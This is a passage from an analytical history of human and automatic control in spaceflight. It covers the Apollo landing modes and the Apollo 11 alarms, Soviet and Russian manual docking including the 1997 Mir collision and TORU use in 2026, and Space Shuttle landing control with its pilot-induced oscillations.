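|---|---|---|
| P63, braking | Aimed the craft and ran the engine | Checked the course |
| P64, approach | Aimed the craft, ran the engine and showed where it would land | Could move the landing point |
| P65, automatic landing | Flew the craft to the surface | Watched |
| P66, rate of descent | Ran the engine to hold the chosen descent rate, and held the chosen tilt | Chose the tilt and the descent rate |
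| P67, manual landing | Held the chosen tilt | Chose the tilt and ran the engine |

P63 began at about 50,000 feet and lasted a little over eight minutes, with the engine pointing forward to slow the craft from orbital speed. Even in this phase, the software would not use altitude readings from the landing radar until the crew, with the ground's agreement, approved them.

At about 7,400 feet, P64 tipped the craft towards upright so that the commander could see the ground ahead. The computer displayed an angle, the other astronaut read it aloud, and the commander looked along that angle on a scale marked on his window to see where the craft would land if he did nothing. He could choose another spot by nudging the hand controller. On the early landings, each nudge moved the target half a degree forward or back, or two degrees to the side, and the computer worked out a new path. *A Manually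 Retargeted Automatic Descent and Landing System for LEM* (Klumpp, 1966) had set out this design three years before its first use. P64 is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer continued to its own landing point unless the commander chose another.

In P66 the commander steered by tilting the craft so that the engine's thrust pushed it sideways, forward or back. His hand controller sent commands to the autopilot, which stopped the rotation and held the new tilt when he let go. Each flick of a switch with his left hand changed the descent rate by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. Eyles calls this mode "semi-manual", which is shared control in the terms used earlier.

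The computer could also have landed the spacecraft by itself, using program P65. NASA's *Mission H-1 Abort from Lunar Powered Descent and Subsequent Rendezvous Techniques Description* (1969), a planning document for Apollo 12, lists P65 as "Landing Phase (Auto)". No commander used it in the six landings, and none ran the engine entirely by hand, so every landing ended in the mode in which commander and computer shared control.

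### The alarms on Apollo 11

On July 20, 1969, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were a little over five minutes into their descent when the computer displayed alarm 1202. *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, lists five alarms, with approximate times measured from the start of the descent. Two came during program P63, at 316 and 356 seconds, and three during program P64, at 552, 578 and 594 seconds.

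The alarms meant the computer had more work than it could finish. The extra load came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need to find the command module if they aborted. Two electrical signals in the radar's connection to the computer were out of step, so the circuits that measured the antenna's direction could not produce a steady reading. They sent the computer up to 6,400 pulses per second for each of two angles. Each pulse took 11.7 microseconds to process, so at the maximum rate the pulses used about 15% of the computer's time. Eyles and his colleagues assumed a loss of about 13%, which fitted what they saw.

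The computer had less than that to spare. It began a new round of navigation and guidance calculations every two seconds, and after the landing radar locked on, it had a margin of perhaps 13%. Aldrin then had it display the difference between the radar's altitude and its own estimate, which cut the margin to 10% or less. Rounds of calculation began to overlap, and each unfinished one kept its working memory. The computer issued a 1202 alarm when no basic block of memory was free for the next job, and a 1201 when it ran out of the larger blocks used for vector calculations.

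The computer then restarted itself. About a year earlier, the programmers had been told to make the software survive a restart in the middle of a landing, mainly in case of a power fault. They made it save its place at regular points, and tested it by pressing a restart button at random during simulations. After each alarm on Apollo 11, the computer resumed the latest round of guidance from its last saved point. It discarded the older unfinished rounds, along with any work the programmers had not marked as essential.

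During P63 this removed the cause of the overload, because Aldrin's altitude display was among the discarded work. He noticed the connection after the second alarm and later asked Houston for a figure he would otherwise have called up himself. During P64 the computer had no optional work left to drop. The calculations that let the commander move the landing point had used up the spare computing capacity, and the alarms continued.

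Two of the programmers disagree about the cause of the alarms. Adler (1998), in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, recalls that someone had set the radar switches wrongly and that the computer kept scheduling unnecessary radar jobs. Eyles replies that the crew followed their procedures, and that the settings would have been harmless if the document defining the electrical connection had required the two signals to be in step. Engineers had found the mismatch while testing an earlier lunar module but had never corrected it. Eyles's version is more convincing because it accounts for how much computer time was lost, and because only three days after the landing he proposed a software change to stop the radar circuits from taking up computer time.

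### Who decided to continue

Mission Control's response owed a lot to an earlier mistake. In a simulation about two weeks before the landing, controllers had ordered an abort because of a 1201 alarm, although the landing could have continued safely. Gene Kranz, the flight director, then had his team review the computer's alarms. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, and Jack Garman, a NASA computer specialist, worked out which ones required an abort. Garman wrote the answers on a sheet that was added to the manual at the last minute, according to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019).

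The prescribed response to a 1202 alarm was to continue unless the alarm came too often or the craft left its course. Garman said go. Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up, and later said he had been too scared to speak. Bales and Kranz agreed, and about half a minute after the alarm, Charlie Duke told the crew to continue.

The astronauts could have aborted by pressing a button, but they did not know what the alarm meant. In *The First Lunar Landing*, an annotated transcript by Jones (1995), Aldrin recalls being "very much in the dark" because nobody had told him about the review. Armstrong said after the flight that the many failures in simulations made a crew quick to abort, whereas on the real flight they were set on landing. That attitude helped here, though it would have been dangerous if the alarm had been serious.

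An abort would have been a wrong intervention. The review reduced the chance of such an error, q in the override model, by giving the controllers a reason to leave a working machine alone, without changing anything on the spacecraft.

### Why Armstrong took over

Armstrong took over because the computer was taking the craft towards West Crater, which was about 165 metres wide and surrounded by boulders up to two or three metres across. Small errors in speed before the descent had put the craft several miles beyond its planned landing point. Armstrong had worked out from the times at which landmarks passed his window that they would overshoot, but the computer had not detected this. He couldn't study the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet. He considered stopping short of the crater, decided that he couldn't, and chose to fly over it.

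At about 650 feet Armstrong took control of the craft's tilt, and 12 seconds later, at about 430 feet, he entered P66. He brought the craft closer to upright, so that it stopped braking and carried on over the crater at nearly 60 feet per second. He then tilted it back to slow down, and landed after 2 minutes and 20 seconds in P66. Dust blown out by the engine made it hard to judge sideways movement, and he said afterwards that he had depended more than he expected on the computer's altitude and speed readings, which Aldrin read to him throughout.

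The computer kept steering through all five alarms and ran the engine until touchdown. Armstrong overrode its choice of landing site, which it could not judge because it could not detect boulders. Aldrin said that they had planned to take over at around 500 feet anyway. The popular story that a pilot rescued the landing from a failed computer therefore misrepresents how the two worked together.

The alarms did affect the takeover indirectly, by keeping both men's attention inside the cabin during P64, when Armstrong would normally have been examining the landing site. His takeover also reduced the computer's load, because P66 needed less calculation than P64. Eyles thinks the change of mode prevented another alarm.

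Eyles also describes a more serious weakness, which nobody noticed at the time. The software had to allow for the delay between a throttle command and the engine's response. The official document gave the delay as 0.3 seconds, but Eyles had programmed an allowance of 0.2 because the simulated thrust already looked steady. Improvements to the engine had cut the delay to about 0.075 seconds, so his figure was also too high, and the thrust swung noticeably during the last part of the first two landings. His colleague Allan Klumpp later calculated that allowing for the documented 0.3 seconds would have made the swings grow. Eyles concludes that the crew would then have had to abort, though he invites someone without a personal stake to check the mathematics. If he is right, this hidden error came closer to making the landing fail than the better-known alarms did.

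Accounts of the landing also tend to exaggerate the shortage of fuel. Jones cites a post-flight analysis that found about 770 pounds left, of which 100 were unusable. The rest would have lasted about 45 seconds, including some 20 seconds reserved for an abort. Fuel sloshing in the tanks had uncovered a sensor and set off the low-fuel light nearly 30 seconds early. Still, the descent took 36 seconds longer than planned, mostly because of the detour, and used roughly 530 extra pounds. Armstrong landed with much less usable fuel than the other five commanders, who each had about 1,100 to 1,200 pounds left.

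### Wrong commands on Apollo 10 and Apollo 14

Two other Apollo flights had trouble with unintended commands. In May 1969, Thomas Stafford and Eugene Cernan flew Apollo 10's lunar module to within about nine miles of the Moon in a rehearsal that did not include a landing. As they prepared to discard its lower half, they had the backup guidance system's mode switch set to automatic instead of attitude hold. The system began turning the lander towards the command module, and the lander gyrated until Stafford steadied it by hand.

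The backup system was working in the mode set by its switch. The crew caused the trouble by mistake and then ended it by flying the spacecraft themselves, so the incident is evidence both for and against human control. Armstrong made a similar but less serious mistake on Apollo 11. He left a switch set to limit his rate of turn to 5 degrees per second instead of 25, so he took longer than planned to turn the landing radar towards the surface.

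On Apollo 14, in early 1971, a hardware fault made the abort switch on the instrument panel send a signal although nobody had pressed it. If that had happened during the descent, the computer would have abandoned the landing and started back to orbit. The switch was there to guarantee that the crew could abort, but the fault could have taken the decision to land away from them.

Eyles had written the code that monitored the switch, and he devised a workaround while the crew were in lunar orbit. Nobody could alter the permanent program, but the astronauts could change values in the small working memory. The procedure first made the software register an abort as already under way, so that it ignored the switch, and then restored the values needed for a normal landing. Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell entered it in 61 keystrokes. The button would then no longer start an abort, so the crew would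 have had to start one through the keyboard.

Apollo 14 showed that a stop button adds a risk of its own even if the operator never makes a mistake, because a faulty contact can cause the same harm as a wrong intervention. The covers that ESA later put over the ATV's buttons would not have protected against a loose piece of metal or a short circuit behind the panel. Requiring two independent signals would have guarded against a false abort but made a real one more likely to fail.

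### Mindell on skill, identity and trust

The Apollo commanders chose not to use the computer's automatic landing program. In *Digital Apollo*, the historian David Mindell looks for the reasons in the pilots' profession as well as in the machine. He starts from an old division in aviation between "chauffeurs", who wanted a stable machine they could simply direct, and "airmen", who wanted one that responded to constant, skilled control. Test pilots belonged to the second tradition, and most of the astronauts came from it. Their professional standing depended on controlling difficult craft, as Mercury's pilots had already insisted, and merely watching a landing would have undermined it.

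Trust is also part of the argument. Software was new, and a commander who let P65 land his craft would have relied on programmers he might hardly know. But P66 depended on those programmers too. On Mindell's account, the contest between human and machine was largely between groups of people. Engineers, managers and astronauts negotiated how much to leave to the programmers, who made their decisions months in advance, and how much to leave to the commander, who decided in the last two minutes. They had a similar argument about repairing the computer. Planners at first expected astronauts to fix it in flight with spare parts, but NASA chose a sealed machine that was reliable enough not to need repair.

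The later landings support Mindell. After Apollo 12, programmers at MIT improved P66 so that a commander could switch the autopilot back to automatic and have it stop any sideways drift, the task Armstrong had found hardest. According to Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, no commander who had this option used it. Armstrong compared it to cruise control in a car, which people use if they are accustomed to it. He and Aldrin had not practised handing control back, so he had not been inclined to try.

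Caution, as well as professional pride, led Apollo commanders to avoid landing automatically. A few hundred feet above the Moon, a commander had good reason to prefer the method he had rehearsed to one that had never landed anybody. Because each commander avoided the automatic mode, it gained no landing record, and the next commander had the same reason to avoid it.

### Whether the takeovers were necessary

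Six takeovers in six landings cannot show that takeover was necessary, because there was no automatic landing to compare them with. If the crews intended to take over whatever happened, their takeovers are little evidence of what the computer would have done. The sample is also very small. Six successes in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 39%, whether the landings were manual or automatic.

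Apollo 11 is the strongest case that a person was needed, but even that case is uncertain. Armstrong guessed that the computer was taking them to the outer slope of West Crater. Fjeld reports a later analysis that put the computer's target more than 500 feet west or north-west of where Armstrong thought it was, a distance nearly as great as the crater's width. Sloshing fuel had been rocking the craft and disturbing his view along the window scale. An automatic landing could have ended on better or worse ground than he feared.

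NASA's uncrewed Surveyor landers give a rough idea of the risk of landing automatically. Five of the seven landed safely on the Moon between 1966 and 1968 without anyone choosing the touchdown spot. This proved that an automatic touchdown was possible, but losing two of seven would have been unacceptable with people aboard. Surveyor was also smaller and simpler than the lunar module, so its record is weak evidence of how well P65, the module's automatic landing program, would have worked.

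Apollo clearly needed someone to look at the ground, and P64 let the commander do that without flying by hand. He could have moved the target to a clear area and left the rest to the computer. Pete Conrad tried moving the target on Apollo 12, but sloshing fuel spoiled his aim too, and he ended up flying around a crater by hand. Technicians then fitted baffles inside the tanks, and the craft flew much more steadily from Apollo 14 on. After that, there was less reason to steer to the landing place by hand, though still a strong case for choosing it by eye.

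Practising manual landings was also dangerous. Astronauts trained in free-flying vehicles that imitated lunar gravity by using a jet engine to support five-sixths of the vehicle's weight. Three of NASA's five research and training vehicles crashed, and all the pilots, including Armstrong, ejected safely. A fair comparison between manual and automatic landing has to include those accidents, although Armstrong thought the trainers were more realistic than any stationary simulator could be.

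The astronaut John Young suggested making it easier to hand control back to the computer by having it show the commander where the craft would come to a hover if he switched to automatic at that moment. Eyles and his colleagues programmed the feature, and in simulations at Cape Canaveral it allowed very precise landings. By then NASA had decided that Apollo 17 would be the last landing, and it did not want to make major software changes for so few flights, so the feature never flew. When NASA took up the question again for the Artemis lander, it still had no crewed automatic landing to learn from.

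## Soviet and Russian docking, 1967 to today

Soviet docking allows a better comparison of manual and automatic control than the Apollo landings, where every commander took over. Between 1968 and 1977, pilots and automatic systems both failed several times to dock Soyuz spacecraft with each other or with space stations. Officials kept changing the rules on who should steer and eventually settled on automatic docking with the crew as a backup. In 1997, a cargo ship punctured the Mir space station when Russian controllers tried manual docking from long range.

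### Designers and cosmonauts

The designers of Soyuz wanted it to dock automatically, with the crew as backup. Gerovitch lists their reasons. An automatic craft could fly without a crew first, which made testing cheaper and crewed flights safer. Cosmonauts would need less training, and entry standards could be lower. Automation would also help correct errors in flight.

The cosmonauts thought the automation of Soyuz went too far. They argued that a person aboard made a mission more reliable by dealing with unexpected situations and repairing equipment. They also wanted engineers to plan the crew's work first and then specify machinery to fit it. Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general who oversaw their training, wrote in his diary that the attempt to make Soyuz fully automatic had put the Soviet Union two or three years behind the United States.

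The two positions were closer than they sound, because the need for uncrewed tests is a good reason to build an automatic docking system but doesn't determine who should steer once a crew is aboard. The dispute was also about jobs. Vasilii Mishin, who became chief designer after Korolev's death, wanted to send his own engineers into space, while the Air Force wanted to keep the seats for its pilots. They agreed on a typical crew of a military commander, a civilian engineer and a researcher from either side.

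On the first crewed Soyuz flight, in April 1967, the automatic orientation system was unreliable and a sensor failed. Vladimir Komarov corrected the craft's attitude by hand, using a method invented during the flight. Then the automatic parachute release failed. Komarov had manual controls for orientation but none that could override the parachute release, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

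### Learning to dock by hand

In October 1968, Georgii Beregovoi, an experienced test pilot, tried to steer Soyuz 3 to a docking target, but he misread the target's indicators and never reached it. The engineers called this human error. Kamanin replied that the controls on the ground simulator differed from those on the craft, and that Beregovoi had not had enough time to adjust to weightlessness. Beregovoi complained that the slightest touch on the hand controllers moved the craft, which was fine for an automatic system but a strain for a person.

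Mishin now had to prove that his manual system worked. He insisted on a manual docking for Soyuz 4 and Soyuz 5 in January 1969, although his minister pressed for the proven automatic system. Vladimir Shatalov rehearsed the docking 800 times on a simulator and then succeeded in orbit. Instructors later required only 150 rehearsals from other trainees. Shatalov's success showed that a pilot could dock the craft after exceptionally long practice, but it was much weaker evidence that a crew with ordinary training could do so when something looked unfamiliar.

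### Three lines of control

Soviet designers adopted a rule that every critical system should have three independent lines of control: automatic control, remote control from the ground, and manual control by the crew. If the automatic system failed, ground controllers or the crew could take over. But although the manual equipment was independent, cosmonauts needed permission from the ground for any critical action, and a 1985 training manual still reserved the most important decisions for mission control.

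In October 1969, the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 metres from Soyuz 7. The cosmonauts asked to approach manually, but while they waited for an answer, the two craft drifted about 3,000 metres apart and a manual approach was no longer possible. The delay reduced the chance of recovery on that attempt (r in the override model) to zero, however skilled the pilots were.

The docking might have failed even with a quicker answer. According to Gerovitch, orbital manoeuvres brought the craft within 55 feet (17 metres) of each other the next day, but the crews failed at every manual attempt because they had no way to determine their relative speed. Officials blamed the cosmonauts. Boris Chertok, the control engineer, later admitted that the designers had overestimated what people could do and had provided too little simulator training for a failure of the automatic approach.

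Asking the ground had worked on Apollo 11, where the computer kept the lander on course while controllers decided, but the Soyuz 8 crew were losing their chance to act as they waited. Ground controllers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the crew may do in particular cases, much as Garman's list settled which alarms required an abort. Without such a rule, a cosmonaut may have to choose between obeying and acting in time. When Alexei Leonov's suit ballooned during his 1965 spacewalk, he chose to act, lowering its pressure without first telling the ground.

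### Soyuz 15 and Soyuz 25

In August 1974, Soyuz 15 approached the Salyut 3 space station automatically. The system miscalculated the distance and accelerated when it should have braked, nearly causing a collision. A second automatic attempt ended in another dangerous pass. The crew then proposed docking by hand, but controllers refused because too little propellant remained, and the two men returned to Earth.

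Engineers said that the crew should have recognised the fault immediately and taken over. Training officials replied that this failure was not on the list of emergencies and that nobody had prepared the crew for it. The design had kept the cosmonauts in what Gerovitch calls "cold reserve", watching passively until they had to replace the machine. Later laboratory experiments examined how hard it is to take over after watching passively.

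Soviet officials also had a diplomatic reason to blame the crew. A Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo the following year, and the Americans, worried about the Soviet rendezvous system, had asked for an explanation. Both cosmonauts received official reprimands and never flew again.

Officials then made two changes that would have been unnecessary if the two cosmonauts' slowness had been the only problem. They set up a group in mission control to prepare procedures for automatic and manual approaches in emergencies and to advise the flight director in real time. They also made pilots responsible for steering the last 200 to 300 metres, so that the pilot would already be steering when a collision was most likely, instead of having to take over suddenly from a failed automatic system.

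The rule lasted three years. In October 1977, the crew of Soyuz 25 steered by hand until they had almost touched the Salyut 6 station. Thinking they were facing its underside instead of the docking port, they quickly turned away. After several more failed attempts, they had too little propellant to back off, and their craft stayed close to the station for several orbits. This makes the controllers' refusal on Soyuz 15 look more reasonable, because a manual attempt with little propellant can leave a crew unable to retreat.

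The cosmonauts had in fact been looking at the docking port, but from a slightly different angle than planned, which the simulator had never shown them. The training manual called repetition the main method of training, and repetition had given them what Gerovitch describes as a "conditional reflex" that prevented them from recognising the port. Even Shatalov's 800 rehearsals would not have prevented this error if they had all shown the expected angle.

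Officials then made automatic docking the norm and allowed crews to take over only if it failed. They also decided never again to send up a crew of only newcomers. One manual failure was weak evidence for reversing the earlier rule, especially since the automatic system had failed twice on Soyuz 15 and the simulator could be improved. But under the new rule, a crew would normally save its propellant and attention for cases in which the automatic system had already failed.

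### Why controllers tested a manual approach to Mir

By the 1990s, uncrewed Progress cargo ships were supplying Russia's Mir station. A radar-based system called Kurs normally guided both Progress and the crewed Soyuz to their docking ports. The pilot aboard Soyuz could take over from Kurs. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* describes how commander Vasily Tsibliev did so in February 1997, when the automatic approach became slightly misaligned within metres of Mir.

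Progress had no pilot aboard, so its manual backup, TORU, worked by remote control. A cosmonaut on Mir used two hand controllers to send radio commands to the ship's thrusters while watching a television picture from a camera on the Progress. According to *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, crews had previously taken over within 200 metres of the station. Flight rules called for abandoning the docking if Kurs failed while the ship was more than a kilometre away.

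After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to import Kurs from Ukraine. Each Progress flight used up one set, and Russia faced a 400% price increase. Russian controllers therefore wanted to find out whether TORU could handle a long approach by itself, a much harder job than finishing a docking that Kurs had almost completed.

On March 4, 1997, ground controllers had Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, take remote control of a Progress cargo ship 8 kilometres away. He could not get the picture from the ship's camera on his monitor, so he abandoned the docking and steered the ship clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. The crew's guesses of how close it came to Mir ranged from 30 to 200 metres.

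Investigators later suspected that either a wrong setting or interference from the Kurs radar had caused the March failure. Controllers repeated the test on June 25 with the radar off, which eliminated the possible interference but also left Tsibliev without measurements of distance and closing speed.

### What Tsibliev could see

Tsibliev took over at a distance of about 6 kilometres. His possible sources of information were poor.

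| Source | Condition during the approach |
|---|---|
| Kurs radar | Off |
| Hand-held laser rangefinder | Progress was not visible through Mir's windows when the crew needed readings |
| Television picture | Low contrast and poor resolution, with Mir against moving clouds |

In NASA's *Progress collision*, Tsibliev recalls that "it was difficult to make out the station", which looked very much like the clouds below it. He had to judge his speed by how quickly Mir's image grew against a grid on the screen. An observer in good conditions might notice a 5% change in speed, but *Collision in Space* concludes that Tsibliev would have been much less sensitive to such changes with the picture he had.

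The Progress was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second when Tsibliev took over, instead of the planned 5. The excess speed was hard to see at first and became obvious only when little room remained to correct it, because the size of the image is inversely proportional to distance. Leaving aside the effects of orbital motion, the image would have grown by about 7% in the first minute, compared with 5% at the planned speed. At 6.5 metres per second, an image seen from 500 metres would more than quadruple in size within a minute.

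Controllers had also told him to save propellant for a later inspection flight around Mir, which encouraged him to brake late. The camera had a narrow view, so he had to keep turning the Progress to hold the station in the picture, and firing the thrusters that turned it could add to its forward speed.

At about 250 metres, roughly a minute before impact, Tsibliev realised that the Progress was coming in too fast. He braked continuously and tried to steer it below the station, but it was still moving at about 3 metres per second when it hit. If the braking was steady, these figures imply that he needed to begin about 20 seconds earlier to stop in time. An American guideline limits closing speed to a thousandth of the distance per second, or 0.25 metres per second at 250 metres. This limit is very cautious, and trained operators can handle faster approaches if they have enough distance to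 stop.

Braking may even have been the wrong response. Simulations after the accident showed that many other manoeuvres, or none at all, would have avoided a collision. The planners had aimed the Progress about a kilometre behind Mir as a precaution, which may explain why it could have passed safely if left alone, but Tsibliev had no way of knowing that from his screen.

The 7-tonne ship struck a solar array and the hull of the Spektr module, and air began to leak out. Tsibliev, the flight engineer Alexander Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale had about 28 minutes before low pressure would force them to leave Mir. Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module to seal. They disconnected or cut the cables running through its doorway and closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision. This saved the station, with the pressure settling at about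 690 millimetres of mercury, down from the normal 760. Mir needed months of repairs.

### Who caused the collision

AP reported that a Russian commission had concluded "beyond any doubt" that Tsibliev and Lazutkin caused the crash. The crew blamed worn-out equipment. Valery Ryumin, who coordinated Russia's side of the joint programme with NASA, said that he pitied them but that they would probably have to pay a fine. But at a NASA review on September 12, 1997, he conceded that people could debate how the test had been run (*Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR*).

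The crew's explanation is not very convincing for the approach itself. *Collision in Space* lists three immediate causes, none of them a breakdown: the ship was closing too fast at the start, Tsibliev noticed too late, and he made the wrong final manoeuvre. But the ship was already going too fast when he took over, and the controllers had made this harder to notice by turning off the radar.

Mir's breakdowns had also worn the crew out. Tsibliev had rested for two days in four months and had slept badly for two weeks. He had last practised on a TORU simulator four months earlier, because Mir had none on board. His pay depended partly on completing the planned tasks, and his docking attempt in March had failed. These conditions made a mistake more likely, though they do not make his final manoeuvre correct.

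Giving other pilots the same task helps separate a pilot's errors from flaws in the plan. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach on Russian simulators, some missed the docking port entirely and others hit the station. Only one braked successfully, by partly ignoring the instructions, according to a Russian specialist. This is the best evidence that the plan was at fault, although many of the simulations shifted the ship's centre of mass, which probably made it harder to control than the real ship.

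That result also illustrates what Gerovitch calls the "paradox of disciplined initiative". Soviet engineers expected cosmonauts to follow the rules exactly and to recognise when to break them. When a crew failed, officials could blame it for lacking initiative if it had followed a bad instruction, or for breaking the rules if it had departed from an instruction.

The crews of Soyuz 8, Soyuz 15 and Soyuz 25 had all taken blame for failures that began with decisions on the ground. The last person in the chain is easy to blame because their action comes just before the harm and is simple to identify. Earlier decisions about simulators, radar or rest involve many people, some of whom may influence the inquiry. Fining a cosmonaut would not have given the next one a distance reading. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* more usefully concludes that engineers should work out how a new system can fail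 and prepare backup plans before relying on it.

### TORU as a backup in 2026

Cosmonauts on the International Space Station still use TORU when Kurs cannot dock a ship. After Progress MS-33 reached orbit on March 22, 2026, one of its two Kurs antennas failed to unfold, according to Interfax's *Russia's Progress MS-33 resupply ship manually docks with ISS* (2026). Two days later, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov steered the ship to its port from a TORU panel inside the station, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). It docked about six minutes later than planned, based on the times in Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS*. Kud-Sverchkov took over because equipment had failed, and the crew had two days' notice, whereas on Mir controllers had switched off the radar themselves to see whether a person could manage without it.

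Cosmonauts still practise manual docking in case the automation fails. In August 2026, Sergei Teteryatnikov and Arutyun Kiviryan each rehearsed four manual Progress dockings at different ports, according to *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automation fails"; Jin, 2026).

Reports disagree about whether the next docking, by Progress MS-35 on September 19, was automatic or manual. Spaceflight Now's *Russian Progress cargo ship arrives at International Space Station* (2026) describes an automatic Kurs approach, with Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina ready to take over but not needed. Huang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *俄罗斯“进步MS-35”货运飞船与国际空间站对接* (2026), cites a statement by the Russian space agency Roscosmos that the docking was manual. Roscosmos operates the ship and should know, but Spaceflight Now gives more detail about what the crew did. Kud-Sverchkov's docking in March is therefore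 the latest clear case of a cosmonaut using the backup.

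## Landing the Space Shuttle, 1977 to 2011

Russian crews act as the backup to an automatic docking system, whereas NASA made the automatic system the backup for Space Shuttle landings. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, had software that could steer it to the runway, but a pilot made all 133 landings. iiab.live's *List of Space Shuttle missions* counts 78 at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, 54 at Edwards Air Force Base in California and one at White Sands in New Mexico.

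### One attempt, without engines

The orbiter landed as a glider, so a pilot who misjudged the approach could not climb away and try again. *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime* (Powers, 1984) describes a final approach at about 19 degrees, roughly six times as steep as an airliner's. At 285 knots, the usual speed on that slope, the orbiter descended more than 150 feet per second. At about 2,000 feet the pilot raised the nose to reduce the slope to about 1.5 degrees, then raised it slightly again just before touchdown. Below 2,000 feet neither the pilot nor the autopilot could actively correct an error in the orbiter's energy (its combined height and speed), so the steep part of the approach was the critical one for both.

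The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1992), written by NASA's outside safety advisers, describes what the automatic system could do at each stage.

| Stage | What the automatic system could do | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, down to Mach 2.5 | Steer | Usually monitored |
| Energy management, down to 10,000 feet | Steer and adjust the energy | Usually took over during this stage |
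| Approach and touchdown | Steer and work the speedbrakes | Steered, and lowered the landing gear and air-speed probes |
| Rollout | No braking | Steered and braked |

Once the return from orbit began, the orbiter flew automatically until someone pressed a button or moved the stick. AOPA's *No Go-Around* reports that commanders typically took over at about the speed of sound and enjoyed the little flying they got to do. The dispute over automatic landing was therefore about the last few minutes of a mission.

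Even when the pilot flew by hand, computers moved the control surfaces. The orbiter could be unstable, depending on its center of gravity, and a person could not have made the constant small corrections it needed. The pilot used the stick to set how fast the nose rose or fell, and the computers calculated how to move the elevons, the hinged surfaces at the back of the wing. When the pilot let go of the stick, the nose stayed close to its current angle.

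Pilots could point the orbiter easily but had difficulty controlling its height. The elevons raised the nose by pushing the back of the craft down, so the orbiter sank before it began to climb. The cockpit was close to the point the craft rotated around, so the pilot felt no vertical motion for about half a second.

### The 1977 oscillation

Fred Haise and Gordon Fullerton ran into these problems on October 26, 1977, in Enterprise, an orbiter that NASA used for landing tests. A modified Boeing 747 carried Enterprise up and released it to glide down. The first four glides ended on a dry lakebed with plenty of room. On the fifth, Haise tried to land precisely on a concrete runway. As he worked the stick to control his descent, Enterprise began to pitch up and down, then rock from side to side. The two oscillations together lasted more than 12 seconds.

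Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot's corrections take effect so late that they add to the motion they were meant to stop, and the pilot responds with larger corrections. Although the name implies that the pilot is at fault, the oscillation also depends on how the craft responds.

Smith (1981) reconstructed the event in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing*. Haise was moving the stick back and forth through more than 20 degrees about once every two seconds, and the elevons swung through about 15 degrees. To swing that far smoothly in that time, the elevons needed a peak speed of about 24 degrees per second, but the software limited them to 20 degrees per second.

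With a two-second cycle, a correction that takes effect one second late lags by 180 degrees and is exactly out of step. The control system may have caused up to 0.38 seconds of that delay. Once the elevons reached their speed limit, they fell further behind the stick. In Smith's calculations, this could add about 70 degrees of lag to the orbiter's pitch.

Two design choices made the oscillation worse. The stick became more sensitive the further the pilot moved it, so Haise's larger corrections had a disproportionate effect. The elevons controlled both pitch and roll, and the software gave priority to pitch when they could not move fast enough for both. Haise therefore had little roll control when a wheel touched the runway and tipped the craft to the right.

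An earlier study had predicted that the orbiter would be prone to this oscillation, so blaming the event on clumsy flying would be unfair. But most early simulators gave little warning. They did not move, and the piloting task was easy. After the flight, NASA used a moving simulator on the ground, but even that produced much less oscillation than an aircraft that imitated the orbiter in the air. Powers concluded that only in-flight simulation was reliable for judging this part of the landing.

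### The filter on the stick

NASA first made landing easier. Pilots flew an F-8 fighter with adjustable delays in its controls and found that a delay like the orbiter's did much more harm when they had to land on an exact spot. Powers explains in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that Shuttle pilots afterwards decided when to touch down based on their speed instead of aiming for a fixed point. Engineers also doubled the force needed to move the stick, so that pilots would notice large movements sooner, and changed how the elevons divided their speed of movement between pitch and roll.

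They then added a filter that Smith and Edwards had designed (*Design of a Nonlinear Adaptive Filter for Suppression of Shuttle Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, 1980). It estimated how often the pilot was moving the stick back and forth. If the stick's position follows A sin(ωt), the root-mean-square of its position is A/√2 and that of its speed is Aω/√2, so dividing the second by the first gives the frequency, ω. The software made this estimate over two to three seconds. As the frequency rose towards the range in which oscillations develop, around half a cycle per second, the filter made the stick less sensitive, especially to large movements.

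The filter reduced the pilot's authority when he was working the stick hardest. This was probably worthwhile, because rapid, rhythmic stick movements close to the ground are more likely to be a developing oscillation than a deliberate manoeuvre. The filter gave some protection against the largest oscillations, but it did not change the delay or the position of the cockpit, and Powers found that it did not make the orbiter significantly easier to fly.

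It also did not prevent a scare on STS-3, the third orbital mission, in March 1982. Just after the main wheels touched the runway, the nose began to drop too early. Jack Lousma, the commander, pulled back on the stick twice, and the nose rose sharply before he brought it down. Fullerton, again in the other seat, called it "a kind of wheelie" in an interview quoted in AmericaSpace's *‘Just Unreal What It Had Done’* (2017). He explained that the link between stick and elevons suited flight but was wrong once the wheels were on the ground. NASA then changed the software. Sim and colleagues report that an oscillation occurred on an early mission despite the filter. They do not name the mission, but it was probably STS-3.

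### How far NASA tested automatic landing

STS-3 was also the closest the automatic system came to landing an orbiter. Sim and colleagues' statement that the system had never been flight tested is true only of the last part of the landing. On STS-2, in 1981, the orbiter had too little energy, and the autopilot corrected this before the crew took over. On STS-3, NASA planned for the autopilot to fly until the orbiter had settled on the shallow path, where Lousma would take over.

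Accounts of that approach differ. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel puts the takeover at 125 feet and says the orbiter was on course with the right energy. In the NASA Johnson Space Center Oral History Project's *Edited Oral History Transcript* (2010), Lousma puts it at 150 to 200 feet and describes poor speed control. The speedbrakes, which open to add drag, first closed and let the orbiter go too fast, then opened and slowed it too much. The low speed triggered a rule that closed them at 4,000 feet, 1,500 feet higher than a pilot would have closed them, so the orbiter sped up again and reached the shallow path too fast.

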